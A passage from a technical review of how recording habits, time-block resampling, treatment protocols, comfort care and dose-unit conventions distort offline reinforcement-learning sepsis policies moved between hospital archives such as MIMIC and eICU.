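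Who counts as a sepsis patient also depends on the definition used. In MIMIC-III, the team identified suspected infection from billing codes and found sepsis in 32% of stays. In Utrecht, where staff assessed patients for sepsis every day, the figure was 14%. The team thought the billing codes had probably inflated the MIMIC-III figure. If so, a policy trained on such a cohort would learn partly from patients who never had sepsis.

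Datasets can also differ in when information became available. Dutch intensive care doctors record a patient's earlier illnesses in a national quality registry within 24 hours of admission. In a retrospective dataset, these illnesses appear to have been known from the start, but a policy choosing the first dose of fluid would not have that information.

More than 85% of the Utrecht patients had at least one measurement of every predictor compared, while about half of the MIMIC-III patients had one for most of the predictors. Utrecht also recorded vital signs more often, but the intervals between laboratory tests were similar.

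Niemantsverdriet and colleagues decided not to test the score on their own patients, so they documented the obstacles without measuring any loss of accuracy. They recommend shared data standards and predictors that hospitals everywhere record. Standards can ensure that a test has the same name and unit in two places, but they cannot recover the calibration of an old analyzer or supply a measurement that nobody made. Restricting a policy to variables that every hospital records may also discard the one that distinguishes patients who need different treatment.

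### A missing test is itself a clue

Doctors usually order a laboratory test because something about the patient worries them. Whether a result is recorded therefore gives information about the patient's condition, which statisticians call informative missingness.

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests. For 233 of them, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival, regardless of the result. They compared the timing of the order with the result for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor of survival in 118.

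The same pattern appears in intensive care records. Liang and colleagues found that patients in MIMIC-IV whose condition was measured more often were more likely to die. In MIMIC-III, nurses wrote only 32% of their notes at night, but night notes were about three times as likely as day notes to describe an acute deterioration.

An algorithm can exploit such patterns, which may be appropriate at the source hospital. Suppose that 20% of patients at each of two hospitals are deteriorating. In any four-hour block, doctors at the source hospital order a lactate test for 80% of those patients and 10% of the others. A patient with a new result then has a 67% chance of deteriorating, and a patient without one has a 5% chance. The target hospital routinely tests 95% of all patients in every block, so the chance is 20% with or without a new result.

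If the policy learned at the source hospital to give more vasopressor whenever a new lactate result appears, it would treat nearly everyone as a likely emergency at a target hospital that tests lactate routinely. At a hospital where staff shortages delay testing, it would treat deteriorating patients without results as safe. Both errors can occur even when the hospitals' patients are alike and respond to drugs in the same way.

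Leaving test counts out of the state does not fully prevent this. If researchers fill gaps with the average for all patients, a value exactly equal to that average reveals a missing test. If they carry the last value forward, a value that stays the same to the last decimal place reveals that nobody repeated the test. A network that reads a patient's history can pick up either signal.

### What carrying the last value forward hides

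Carrying the last value forward makes a result from ten minutes ago indistinguishable from one taken twelve hours ago. The policy would give the same dose to a patient in crisis now with a lactate of 6.0 mmol/L and to one who had that lactate in a crisis last night but has since recovered so well that nobody saw a reason to test again.

The age of the latest test result also varies with hospital routine. If one hospital repeats a test every two hours and another every twelve, the latest result is on average one hour old at the first and six hours old at the second. A policy trained at the first hospital has learned how to respond to a recent value, but at the second it would often respond the same way to that value when it is many hours old.

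Liang and colleagues used a repair in which old values lose influence with time. When a variable has no new measurement, their model replaces it with

estimate = ξ × last value + (1 − ξ) × average for all patients, where ξ = exp(−max(0, wδ + b)).

Here δ is the time since the last measurement, and the algorithm learns w and b from the data. For example, if w is 0.1 per hour, b is 0 and the average lactate is 2.0, a lactate of 6.0 counts as 5.6 after one hour, 4.2 after six and 3.2 after twelve. The model also receives the time since each variable was last measured, the number of measurements so far, the share of values that are missing and the measurement frequency over the past six hours.

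The formula moves an old value toward the average whether the patient's lactate has since returned to normal or doubled. The decay rate and the average come from the training data. If doctors at the source hospital stop testing patients who improve, fast decay toward a normal value is sensible there, but it would be dangerous at a hospital where doctors skip tests because the unit is busy.

Including how often staff measured something in the policy's inputs makes the policy more dependent on local ordering habits, but leaving it out discards a real sign of severity. The choice would be easier if researchers knew why staff ordered each test, since the frequency of routine tests indicates little about severity. Intensive care archives rarely record the reason.

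### Policies moved between three archives

To test how policies built on these recording patterns transfer, Liang and colleagues trained on each of the three archives and applied the resulting policies to the other two without adaptation. The table gives the FQE scores, with the clinicians' estimated value in the last row.

| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-III | Tested on MIMIC-IV | Tested on eICU |
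|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.679 | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.559 | 0.634 | 0.568 |
| eICU | 0.551 | 0.556 | 0.604 |
| Clinicians | 0.528 | 0.521 | 0.534 |

Every transferred policy still scored above the local clinicians, as in the earlier external tests. But this study used one outcome, death in hospital, and estimated the clinicians' value in each archive, so the policies' leads can be compared across archives. The lead shrank after transfer. The MIMIC-III policy led the clinicians by 0.151 in MIMIC-III and by 0.028 in eICU.

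Some of that decline occurred because the eICU data contained no clinical notes, which contributed a lot in Boston. A version of the policy trained on MIMIC-III without text scored 0.574, a lead of only 0.046. The lead in eICU is 0.018 smaller than that, so most of the apparent loss could come from the missing notes.

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital. A policy trained on MIMIC-III scored 0.061 below the locally trained policy on MIMIC-IV and 0.042 below it on eICU. On this measure, the policy lost at least as much performance when moved to a different archive from the same hospital as when moved to other hospitals.

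The two Boston archives cover different periods, so treatment may have changed between them. The available notes also differ. MIMIC-III had nursing notes at 94% of decisions and radiology reports at 41%, while the MIMIC-IV data had no nursing notes but had radiology reports at 84% of decisions. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, but it shows that a policy can lose estimated value without a change of hospital.

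Results from within eICU are consistent with this. Liang and colleagues trained on 146 of its hospitals and tested on the other 62. The average score over five such splits was 0.600, almost the same as the 0.604 from the ordinary split. These hospitals share one archive format, which may have made transfer easier, and training on many hospitals at once may also have helped.

Most of the policy's estimated benefit depended on recording patterns. When Liang and colleagues removed all the features that describe missing data, the policy's MIMIC-III score fell from 0.679 to 0.548, and its lead over clinicians fell from 0.151 to 0.020. They conclude from the transfer results that such features carry over between institutions. However, they did not compare transfer with and without the features, so the results don't show whether the features helped or hurt the policies' small leads. FQE scores are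 also estimated from the same kind of records, so they would not expose an error that affects both the policy and the estimate.

### When averaging puts a treatment before its cause

Measurements and treatments happen at irregular times, but most algorithms expect regular steps, so researchers usually divide each hospital stay into equal blocks of time and average or total the values in each block. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 used data processed this way. Of the other seven, only one explicitly modeled irregular decision times.

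Grouping records into time blocks can hide whether a measurement came before or after a treatment. Suppose a patient's blood glucose is 13 mmol/L at 09:00, a nurse raises the insulin rate at 09:14, and two more readings before noon are 11 and 9. If the state and the treatment both come from the block between 08:00 and 12:00, the state has an average glucose of 11. That average includes two readings that the extra insulin had already lowered, so the state contains part of the treatment's effect. Frost and colleagues cite recent research on this error, known as look-ahead bias.

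The recommended remedy is to take the state from the block before the treatment. This can make the reason for a treatment look like its result. For example, suppose a patient's glucose rises from 7 to 11 and a clinician responds by giving more insulin. The state then has a glucose of 7 and the next state has a glucose of 11, so it appears that the patient received extra insulin while their glucose was normal and that their glucose then rose.

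Frost and colleagues measured how often this reversal occurs in real records. They searched the MIMIC-IV records of 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin infusions for glucose readings followed within four hours by a matching change in insulin. They found 39,342 cases of high glucose followed by an insulin increase, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 cases of low glucose followed by a decrease or stop, with a median delay of 8 minutes. Dividing the records into blocks reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of these pairs, and longer blocks reversed more of them.

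The share is so high because a reading and the response to it end up in the wrong order when both fall into the same block. If the response comes L minutes after the reading, blocks last B minutes and readings are equally likely at any point in a block, this happens with probability 1 − L/B. For a delay of 14 minutes, that is 77% with one-hour blocks and 94% with four-hour blocks.

By the same formula, if nurses respond in 14 minutes at one hospital and 90 minutes at another, four-hour blocks reverse 94% of pairs at the first and 63% at the second. Insulin would then seem to have different effects at the two hospitals even if every patient responded to it identically, and the record from the hospital with faster nurses would be more misleading.

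Averaging also hides abnormal readings. Glucose readings of 3.0, 7.0 and 8.0 within a block average 6.0, which is normal, although the first is dangerously low. In MIMIC-IV, averaging hid many low and high glucose episodes, and blocks often merged two or more insulin decisions into one dose that nobody had chosen.

Sepsis policies are likely to have similar problems, since doctors also respond quickly to falling blood pressure. If a record places the vasopressor before the low pressure that prompted it, the drug could look harmful. Frost and colleagues counted reversals only for insulin, so their figures do not show how common reversals are in sepsis data.

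### A simulated trial of the damage

Real records can show that blocks distort the data, but not how much worse patients would fare as a result. Frost and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal testing. They used 18 of its 30 virtual patients to generate training data, six to tune the methods and six for the final test.

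The researchers changed the simulator so that the time between insulin decisions varied randomly from 10 minutes to two hours. To stand in for a competent clinician, they trained a program by trial and error, stopping at about 70–80% of its best performance to leave room for improvement. They then used it to generate 10 million steps of data.

They then prepared four versions of these data. One kept the original decision times. An interpolated version treated every 10-minute step as a new decision, so an infusion held for an hour became six decisions. The other two averaged the data over two-hour and four-hour blocks. The team trained policies on each version by imitation, IQL and CQL, with 50 runs for each combination of version and method, and tested them on the six remaining patients.

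IQL and CQL clearly beat the simulated clinician when trained on the original decision times. Performance fell with interpolation, further with two-hour blocks and most with four-hour blocks. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the unprocessed data. IQL trained on the interpolated data was the only policy trained on resampled data to beat the clinician, and it did so modestly.

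Interpolation must fail for another reason, because it does not reverse causes and effects. A policy trained on decisions every 10 minutes may choose a high insulin rate that is safe only if it is soon reduced. If the next decision comes two hours later, the patient receives too much. But these policies also performed poorly when the simulator allowed a decision every 10 minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate, because interpolation turns a single two-hour infusion into 12 decisions, each of which can put the patient in a state unlike those in the training data.

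*The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026), an earlier version of the study, reports the same pattern in a much simpler setting. A program had to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping into lava. It scored 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, and the time between its decisions varied from one to three steps. Only policies trained on the original timing did better than the expert that had produced the data.

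The diabetes simulator may overstate the performance loss. Its policies received only glucose, the insulin rate, the time of day and recent carbohydrates, so averaging glucose removed much of their information. A sepsis policy with dozens of variables might recover some of that information from the other variables. The simulator's random decision timing is also unrealistic, since clinicians decide sooner when a patient is getting worse. Realistic timing could make the problem smaller or larger, because it would contain information that is lost when data are grouped into time blocks.

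### Why matching test data conceal the error

Frost and colleagues also estimated each policy's value from the stored data, as a hospital study would have to, and compared the estimate with the return the policy achieved in the simulator. The estimates were reasonably accurate for IQL and CQL policies trained on the unprocessed and interpolated data. For policies trained on two-hour or four-hour blocks, FQE predicted 1.5 to 3 times the returns they achieved.

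In the glucose example, four-hour blocks recorded a sensible response as insulin followed by rising glucose. An algorithm trained on many such records may learn that less insulin is better. An estimator that uses the same blocks picks up the same false relationship, so it shares the policy's error and predicts that giving less insulin will do well.

Holding back some patients does not help, because blocks distort their data in the same way as the training patients' data. It protects against chance patterns that appear only in the training patients. In the simulator study, FQE made its overoptimistic predictions for patients that neither the policy nor the estimator had seen in training.

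Testing a policy on another hospital's archive may not help much either if researchers process it with the same code. The AI Clinician and VentAI both used four-hour steps. An external archive cut into the same blocks would contain many of the same reversals, and a policy that exploited them could score well on both archives. Some of the agreement between hospitals in the earlier external tests may therefore come from shared processing.

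A better test would score the policy against the original event times, even if the training data used blocks. This would expose reversals created by the processing, but it could not correct errors already in the archive, such as a 09:14 dose change that a nurse entered at the end of a shift.

### One, two, four or eight hours

Shorter blocks should do less damage. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) examined whether they lead to better sepsis policies. They used 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III, of which 5.9% ended in death, and divided the same patients' data into blocks of one, two, four and eight hours. They paired each state with the treatment from the following block, scaled the fluid levels to the block length and trained every policy with BCQ.

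Policies with different time steps are hard to compare because each is normally scored on its own version of the test data. Sun and Tang therefore converted the recommendations so that they could score every policy on every version. They turned each four-hour recommendation into four identical one-hour ones. To score a one-hour policy on four-hour data, they used only its recommendation at the start of each block and repeated it for the rest of the block.

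The study estimated each policy's value with a form of weighted importance sampling (WIS), scoring survival as 100 and death as 0. On this scale, the clinicians' value was 94.1. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would be as informative as the weighted sample. The table shows results for batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) with a fixed model of the clinicians' behavior, the more stable of two versions tested. The study chose a separate policy for each combination of training and test step.

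| Step used in training | Value on one-hour test data (95% interval) | Effective sample size | Value on four-hour test data (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) | 144 |

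On four-hour test data, the four policies were almost indistinguishable, partly because a policy that could react every hour had no chance to do so. On one-hour data, the estimates differed more, and the eight-hour policy's estimate fell below the clinicians'. The four-hour policy had the highest estimate but the smallest effective sample size.

Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, but the evidence is weak because all the intervals overlap. With the other version of BCQ, which learned its model of the clinicians during training, the ranking changed between test sets.

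Liang and colleagues got a different result on MIMIC-III. Their policies scored 0.661 with one-hour steps, 0.673 with two-hour steps, 0.679 with four-hour steps and 0.658 with eight-hour steps. They scored each policy on data divided using that policy's step length, so any distortion from the four-hour blocks could have raised the four-hour estimate. The effective sample sizes they reported ranged from 3.9 to 7.4 patients, far too few to check the scores usefully by reweighting.

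Shorter steps make evaluation harder because each stay contains more decisions. Suppose a clinician's choice matches the policy's 90% of the time. Over 12 four-hour steps, 28% of stays would match throughout (0.9¹²), but over 48 one-hour steps only 0.6% would. A team can choose long steps that distort the data or short steps that leave few patients for the test. A hospital with different charting intervals may not be able to use the same step. If it charts blood pressure every two hours, a one-hour policy would receive a carried-forward value at every other step.

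### Keeping the original decision times

A semi-Markov decision process avoids fixed steps by making the time until the next decision part of the model. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, proposed this approach for medical records, which they argued do not fit the usual assumption of regular decisions. Frost and colleagues used it in the diabetes experiment. The target for the Q-value becomes

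r + γ^Δt V(s′)

where Δt is the time until the next decision and r is the discounted reward collected in between. With γ at 0.99 per 10-minute step, the value of the next state counts for 99% if the next decision comes after 10 minutes and for 89% if it comes after two hours. The algorithm can thus learn that a high insulin rate is riskier when it will run for longer.

On real records, the estimated gains from modeling variable intervals have been modest. In Liang and colleagues' tests on MIMIC-III, adding variable intervals raised their method's score from 0.507 to 0.518 without their missing-data features, and from 0.679 to 0.689 with them. In their comparison of existing methods, Fatemi and colleagues' semi-Markov version of BCQ scored 0.501 and ordinary BCQ scored 0.452, both below the clinicians' 0.528.

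The method also requires the time of each decision. The simulator recorded every decision, including those that left the insulin rate unchanged. A hospital record shows when a nurse changed an infusion, but seldom when a doctor looked at the patient and decided not to change it. Six hours of careful watching can therefore produce the same data as six hours of neglect.

Even with perfect records, the time between recorded states depends on the source hospital's staffing and rounds. The model learns this timing as part of T(s′, Δt | s, a), the joint probability of the next state and the time taken to reach it. If doctors at the source review a patient every hour and those at the target every four hours, a dose that was safe at the source because someone would soon adjust it may run for too long at the target. Researchers can use the original timestamps to measure this difference before moving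 a policy, but the source records contain few examples of what happens when that dose runs for four hours.

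## How treatment protocols shape what the policy learns

A treatment protocol is a hospital's usual rule for when to give a drug, how much to give and what to give with it. Some protocols are written, and others are habits that doctors share. Protocols affect which patients receive a treatment for unrecorded reasons, which treatments appear in the records, which treatments are given together and what a recorded dose means. Any of these can make a drug seem to work differently at two hospitals whose patients respond to it identically.

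### One drug, two hospitals and opposite conclusions

Confounding is distortion that arises when something unrecorded influences both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose half the patients in one recorded state are severely ill and half are mildly ill, but nothing in the record distinguishes them. Without a certain drug, 90% of mild patients and 50% of severe patients survive. The drug raises survival by 5 percentage points in both groups. Doctors at hospital S give it to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Doctors at hospital T do the reverse, perhaps because they think the sickest patients can't tolerate it.

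At S, 80% of treated patients are severe cases, so the survival rate among all treated patients is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.63. Only 20% of untreated patients are severe cases, and the survival rate for that whole group is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82.

| | Records at S | Records at T | True value at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Withhold the drug | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
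| Local doctors' mixture | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

An algorithm learns to avoid the drug when trained at S and to give it when trained at T. As with the unrecorded patient types, neither more records nor pessimism would correct the error at S. Zhao notes that conservative and implicit Q-learning cannot recover a causal effect that the data do not identify.

If researchers then test S's policy on T's records, its estimated survival falls from 0.82 to 0.58, turning a 9.5-point lead over the doctors into a 14.5-point deficit. The policy's true survival rate is 0.70 at both hospitals, 2.5 points below the doctors', so the gain at S was false and the policy's performance did not change between hospitals. The opposite test is just as misleading. T's policy of treating everyone is truly 2.5 points better than the doctors at both hospitals, but on S's records it would appear 9.5 points worse.

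Real hospitals probably differ less than this. At a hospital that treats 60% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones, S's policy would have an estimated survival of 0.74 and would still appear to beat the doctors, but by 1.5 points instead of 9.5. Liang and colleagues found leads that shrank after transfer, and differences in which patients get treated could explain part of that. If the second hospital chose patients exactly as S does, the harmful policy would keep its whole apparent lead. Doctors in most places give vasopressors to their sickest patients, so a policy may look good at several hospitals because they share the same bias.

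Sepsis research shows signs of this bias. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) note in *Trajectory Inspection* that a policy of giving no drugs has sometimes scored well against current practice under the same evaluation methods that researchers use to support learned policies. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review, found that two adequately powered randomized trials showed no survival benefit from starting vasopressors early in unselected patients. Observational studies disagreed, which the review attributes mainly to confounding by severity and to differing definitions of "early" treatment and "complete" fluid resuscitation.

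### Comfort care in the records

When doctors and families agree that a patient will not recover, the aim of care may change from survival to comfort. Doctors may then stop vasopressors or decide not to increase them. If the archive does not record the change of aim, it shows a very sick patient receiving less and less treatment.

How often doctors limit life-sustaining treatment varies widely. *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* describes the Ethicus study, which followed 4,248 patients in 37 European units who died or had life-sustaining treatment limited. Doctors withdrew treatment from 33% of them, and the share ranged from 5% to 69% between countries. Of the patients whose treatment was limited, 59% were on vasopressors when doctors first limited it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* reports that limits have become more common over time,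 and *Variability in forgoing life-sustaining treatment practices in critically Ill patients* cites a study that linked septic shock to more frequent limits.

The resulting error depends on how the algorithm learns. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients in a given clinical state will die whether or not vasopressors are continued. Doctors stop vasopressors for 41 of those 60 at one hospital and 3 at another. A policy that imitates doctors learns to stop them for 41% of patients in that state if it is trained on the first hospital's data, and for 3% if it is trained on the second's.

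A policy that learns from survival makes the opposite mistake. In the example, no patient survives after the drug is stopped. Among patients who continue it, 40 of 59 survive at the first hospital (68%) and 40 of 97 at the second (41%). Continuing the drug appears to save many lives, especially at the first hospital, although it saves none. The policy could therefore recommend aggressive treatment for dying patients. Methods that combine imitation with estimated values could make both errors to some degree.

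*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* looked for the imitation error in its two sepsis policies. MedDT copies clinicians and takes the patient's earlier doses as an input, while HCT-RL uses conservative Q-learning without those doses. The researchers replaced lactate values in MIMIC-III test records with 15 levels, from low to extremely high, and left everything else unchanged. Guidelines recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation, so treatment should increase as lactate rises.

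HCT-RL's combined intensity of fluid and vasopressor treatment rose by about 10%, while MedDT's fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate before partly recovering. MedDT's estimated value was slightly higher (65.3 compared with 63.4), so anyone choosing between the policies by estimated value would have picked MedDT despite its suspicious response.

The paper attributes MedDT's response to comfort care, but the data contained no labels for comfort care. Retraining MedDT without the patients who probably received it would be a stronger test. Changing lactate while leaving earlier doses in place may also create combinations that real patients never have. The evidence that MedDT got worse on MIMIC-IV is mixed. The sensitivity score of 0.10 came from one training run, while the average over five runs was 0.060 on MIMIC-III and 0.062 on MIMIC-IV. A more worrying result came from another audit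 on MIMIC-IV, also from a single run, in which MedDT gave less vasopressor when low blood pressure occurred with a fast heart rate and high lactate than when blood pressure alone was low.

Researchers can try to remove comfort-care patients before training. Ji and colleagues describe the AI Clinician's rule, which excludes patients who received vasopressors, were off them at the end of the data window and died within 24 hours of that point. The rule misses patients who move to comfort care later. One patient in their study had advanced lung cancer and moved to comfort care 12 days after the window closed. The learned model predicted 90-day survival in every simulated course for this patient. The rule would also exclude a patient who died because doctors stopped vasopressors too early, and the training data needs to include such mistakes. If the date of the switch to comfort care were recorded,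 researchers could end the patient's data there instead of excluding the patient.

### Too little variation to learn from

If every doctor followed one protocol exactly, patients in the same state would all get the same treatment, and the records would contain nothing about the alternatives. In practice doctors make exceptions, but a policy can depend on very few of them.

The AI Clinician excluded any treatment that doctors had given fewer than five times in a given patient state. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers' reply to critics, describes this exclusion as a safety feature. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the model and found that five was a low threshold. In one state, the policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor dose of 0.13 µg/kg/min over four hours, while doctors most often gave 30 mL and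 no vasopressor. The patient they examined in this state was recovering normally from heart bypass surgery.

Only six training patients in that state had received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 survived (92%). If the two treatments were equally good, the chance of all six surviving would still be 60% (0.92⁶).

Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely given the treatment that the policy recommended. These states made up about a quarter of the training data, and doctors had chosen the recommended treatment 1.5% of the time on average. In 99 of the states, the doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended vasopressors in 87. When a protocol reserves a drug for patients with low blood pressure, the few other patients who receive it are exceptions, often for reasons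 missing from the record. A policy trained on data from a hospital with different exceptions could recommend a different treatment.

Even common treatments may not vary in a useful way. In *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tested whether knowing fluid and vasopressor doses helps predict how sepsis will progress. They trained models on 33,779 patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU to predict changes in three severity scores 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead. Some models received the doses given over those hours, and others received only average doses, which carry no information about the patient.

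Setting every dose to zero or shuffling doses between patients changed the models' typical prediction error by no more than 0.1 standard deviations. In a second experiment, the patient's state predicted the doses poorly, especially for fluid. Doctors therefore did vary their treatment, but the variation had little measurable effect on severity.

Park and colleagues suggest that practice at a well-resourced Boston hospital may be too consistent for a policy to learn from. But their data also included eICU's many hospitals, so consistent practice in Boston cannot be the whole explanation. The AI Clinician's developers, by contrast, describe "huge variability in practice" in sepsis resuscitation. Both descriptions could be right if doctors choose from a wide range of doses that have similar effects. Park and colleagues add that their method of filling in missing data may have made patients look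 too similar, and that a better model might have used the doses more effectively.

Confounding could also hide a real effect. If doctors in the two-hospital example treated 56% of severe patients and 44% of mild ones, treated and untreated patients would survive at the same rate. Knowing who received the drug would not improve predictions of survival, even though the drug saves five lives per hundred patients treated.

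### Treatments that arrive together

Sepsis policies usually choose only fluids and vasopressors, but doctors give other treatments at the same time. *The impact of norepinephrine dose reporting heterogeneity on mortality prediction* (Morales, Wendel-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that among 4,086 septic shock patients from MIMIC-IV, 84% needed a ventilator, 21% needed kidney replacement therapy, and 57% received a second vasopressor within 24 hours.

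Protocols often link other drugs to the norepinephrine dose. Morales and colleagues give 0.25 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine as the suggested dose for starting vasopressin, hydrocortisone (a steroid) or both. That dose falls in the AI Clinician's second-highest vasopressor level, 0.22–0.45 µg/kg/min. At a hospital that follows the suggestion, the effect attributed to that level includes the effects of the added drugs. Patients at the same level may be receiving norepinephrine alone at a hospital with a different trigger for adding them.

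Suppose moving to a higher norepinephrine level raises survival by 2 percentage points and a steroid raises it by 6. If everyone at the higher level gets the steroid and nobody at the lower level does, the higher level appears to add 8 points. At a target hospital that does not use the steroid, moving patients to the higher level would add only 2 points. It would also add only 2 at a hospital that gives the steroid to all patients in shock, because those patients already have the other 6.

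A treatment's effect can also depend on other treatments given with it. For example, ventilators may change the effect of large volumes of fluid. Including ventilator use in the state would help an algorithm learn this only if the source data included patients who needed a ventilator but had none available.

Whether the companion treatment follows the policy's recommendation depends on how the target hospital organizes care. If nurses start the steroid whenever norepinephrine passes a threshold, they will also start it when the policy raises the dose past that threshold. If doctors start it on their own judgment, they may not start it when a program chose the dose. Park and colleagues suggest including treatments such as antibiotics and ventilation in future models. This would separate some of the treatments' effects but divide the records among many more treatment combinations.

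### The same number for different doses

Norepinephrine comes as a salt, and hospitals may report the weight of either the salt or the active molecule, called the base. According to Morales and colleagues, a dose reported as tartrate is twice the base dose, and one reported as bitartrate is 1.89 times the base dose. MIMIC-IV reports the base dose.

A patient receiving 0.20 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine base is in the AI Clinician's 0.08–0.22 dose level. A hospital that reports doses as norepinephrine tartrate would record the same infusion as 0.40, which is in the next level up. If staff there followed a recommendation of 0.30 from a policy trained on base doses, the patient would get half the intended drug. The error also changes the patient state if it includes the SOFA organ failure score, in which norepinephrine doses above 0.1 get the highest circulation score. A patient on 0.06 of base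 would get that score at the hospital that reports tartrate, because the dose would be recorded as 0.12.

Morales and colleagues estimated that a peak dose of 1 µg/kg/min corresponded to a predicted 28-day mortality of 83% if the dose was expressed as base and 54% if it was expressed as tartrate. At 0.1 µg/kg/min, the predictions were 27% and 24%. Confusion about units would therefore cause the largest prediction errors in the sickest patients.

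Staff may not know which convention their hospital uses. Mongardon, de Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Norepinephrine formulation for equivalent vasopressive score*, cite a survey in which half of 820 respondents did not know which formulation their unit used. They calculate that guidance to add vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches 0.25–0.5 µg/kg/min could mean from 1.2 to 4.8 mg of norepinephrine an hour for an 80 kg adult. The product a hospital stocks doesn't show which convention it uses either. The hospitals in the VASSPR vasopressin trial use bitartrate but dose it in base units, as *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* explains.

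Dose categories can cause problems even when the units are correct. The AI Clinician's four nonzero levels are quartiles of the nonzero doses in the source data. If researchers recalculate the quartiles at a hospital that uses higher doses, "level 3" refers to more drug there, so a policy can appear to agree with local doctors even though it learned "level 3" as a lower dose. If they keep the original boundaries, many patients may fall into the top level, where 0.5 and 2.0 µg/kg/min count as the same action.

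### Protocols that change during data collection

An archive that covers many years, such as MIMIC-III, combines several protocols. *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* describes how vasopressin use increased in the early 2000s on the basis of small studies, before a large trial in 2008 found no difference in 28-day mortality.

If other care improves while a drug becomes more common, the drug can appear to improve survival even if it has no effect. Suppose survival rises from 70% in an earlier group of patients to 80% in a later group of the same size because patients receive antibiotics sooner. Use of a drug with no effect rises from 20% to 60% between the same groups. In the combined data, 77.5% of treated patients survive, compared with 73.3% of untreated patients. A policy trained on these data would recommend the drug. Its apparent benefit of about 4 points would disappear at a hospital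 whose records all come from the later period.

Testing on randomly held-back patients would not reveal the error, because they come from the same mixture of years as the training patients. Zhao therefore recommends splitting data by time and by site. Training on the early group and testing on the later one would expose the false benefit here, since the drug makes no difference within either period.

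### Richer records and sensitivity analysis

The most direct remedy for confounding is to record what doctors know. Ji and colleagues suggest adding information such as recent surgery and cancer to the state. Clinical notes may contain some of what doctors know, but *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* points out that clinicians often don't record their overall impression of a patient.

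A partial record of severity may not be enough. Suppose hospital S adds a note that classifies patients as mild or severe and is right 90% of the time in each group. Comparing only patients with the same note reduces the drug's apparent harm from 19 points to 6, but the algorithm still learns to avoid the drug. The note would have to be right about 97% of the time for the drug to look beneficial.

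Sensitivity analysis, such as the E-value in OVISS, instead tests how much an unrecorded factor could change the results. The analyst sets a limit, Γ, on how much the factor could change the odds of treatment between two patients with the same record, then calculates the best and worst results possible within that limit. At hospital S, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, a ratio of 16. Even if the drug had no effect, a factor with a ratio of 2.7 could explain the whole gap between 0.63 and 0.82, provided it predicted survival perfectly. An analyst who set Γ at 2 would wrongly conclude that the drug is harmful, while one who set it at 3 would conclude that the records can't show whether it is.

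*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that when confounding affects every decision, the bias in a policy's estimated value can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. For example, if an unrecorded factor makes each decision's weight 10% too large, the weight of a stay with 18 decisions is too large by a factor of 5.6 (1.1¹⁸).

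Namkoong and colleagues get more useful limits by assuming that confounding affects only one decision. In their sepsis example, that decision is whether to give antibiotics on arrival, when undiagnosed heart failure might delay the diagnosis of sepsis. They assume that staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. This assumption is less convincing for vasopressors, because doctors keep adjusting the dose while looking at the patient.

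*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) applies sensitivity limits to policy learning itself. It uses a sepsis simulator that hides patients' diabetes status, like the one in Killian and colleagues' transfer experiment. Ignoring the confounding gave inaccurate value estimates, particularly for diabetic patients. With the limits, the method found policies that improved on the poor treatment courses it started from, although it underestimated the improvement. These results cover 10 diabetic and 10 nondiabetic courses, and a real hospital would not know how large to make the limits.

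### Using differences in practice as evidence

Variation in treatment is most informative when it is unrelated to how sick the patient is. An instrumental variable changes the chance of treatment, affects the outcome only through that treatment, and has no connection with unrecorded severity. A doctor's habits or a hospital's drug budget might qualify. The VASSPR protocol notes that some institutions limit vasopressin because of its cost.

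Suppose hospital V has the same kinds of patients as S but gives the drug to all severe patients and 60% of mild ones, or 80% overall. Survival is 0.725 at S, which treats 50%, and 0.74 at V. Dividing the difference in survival by the difference in treatment gives

(0.74 − 0.725) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.05,

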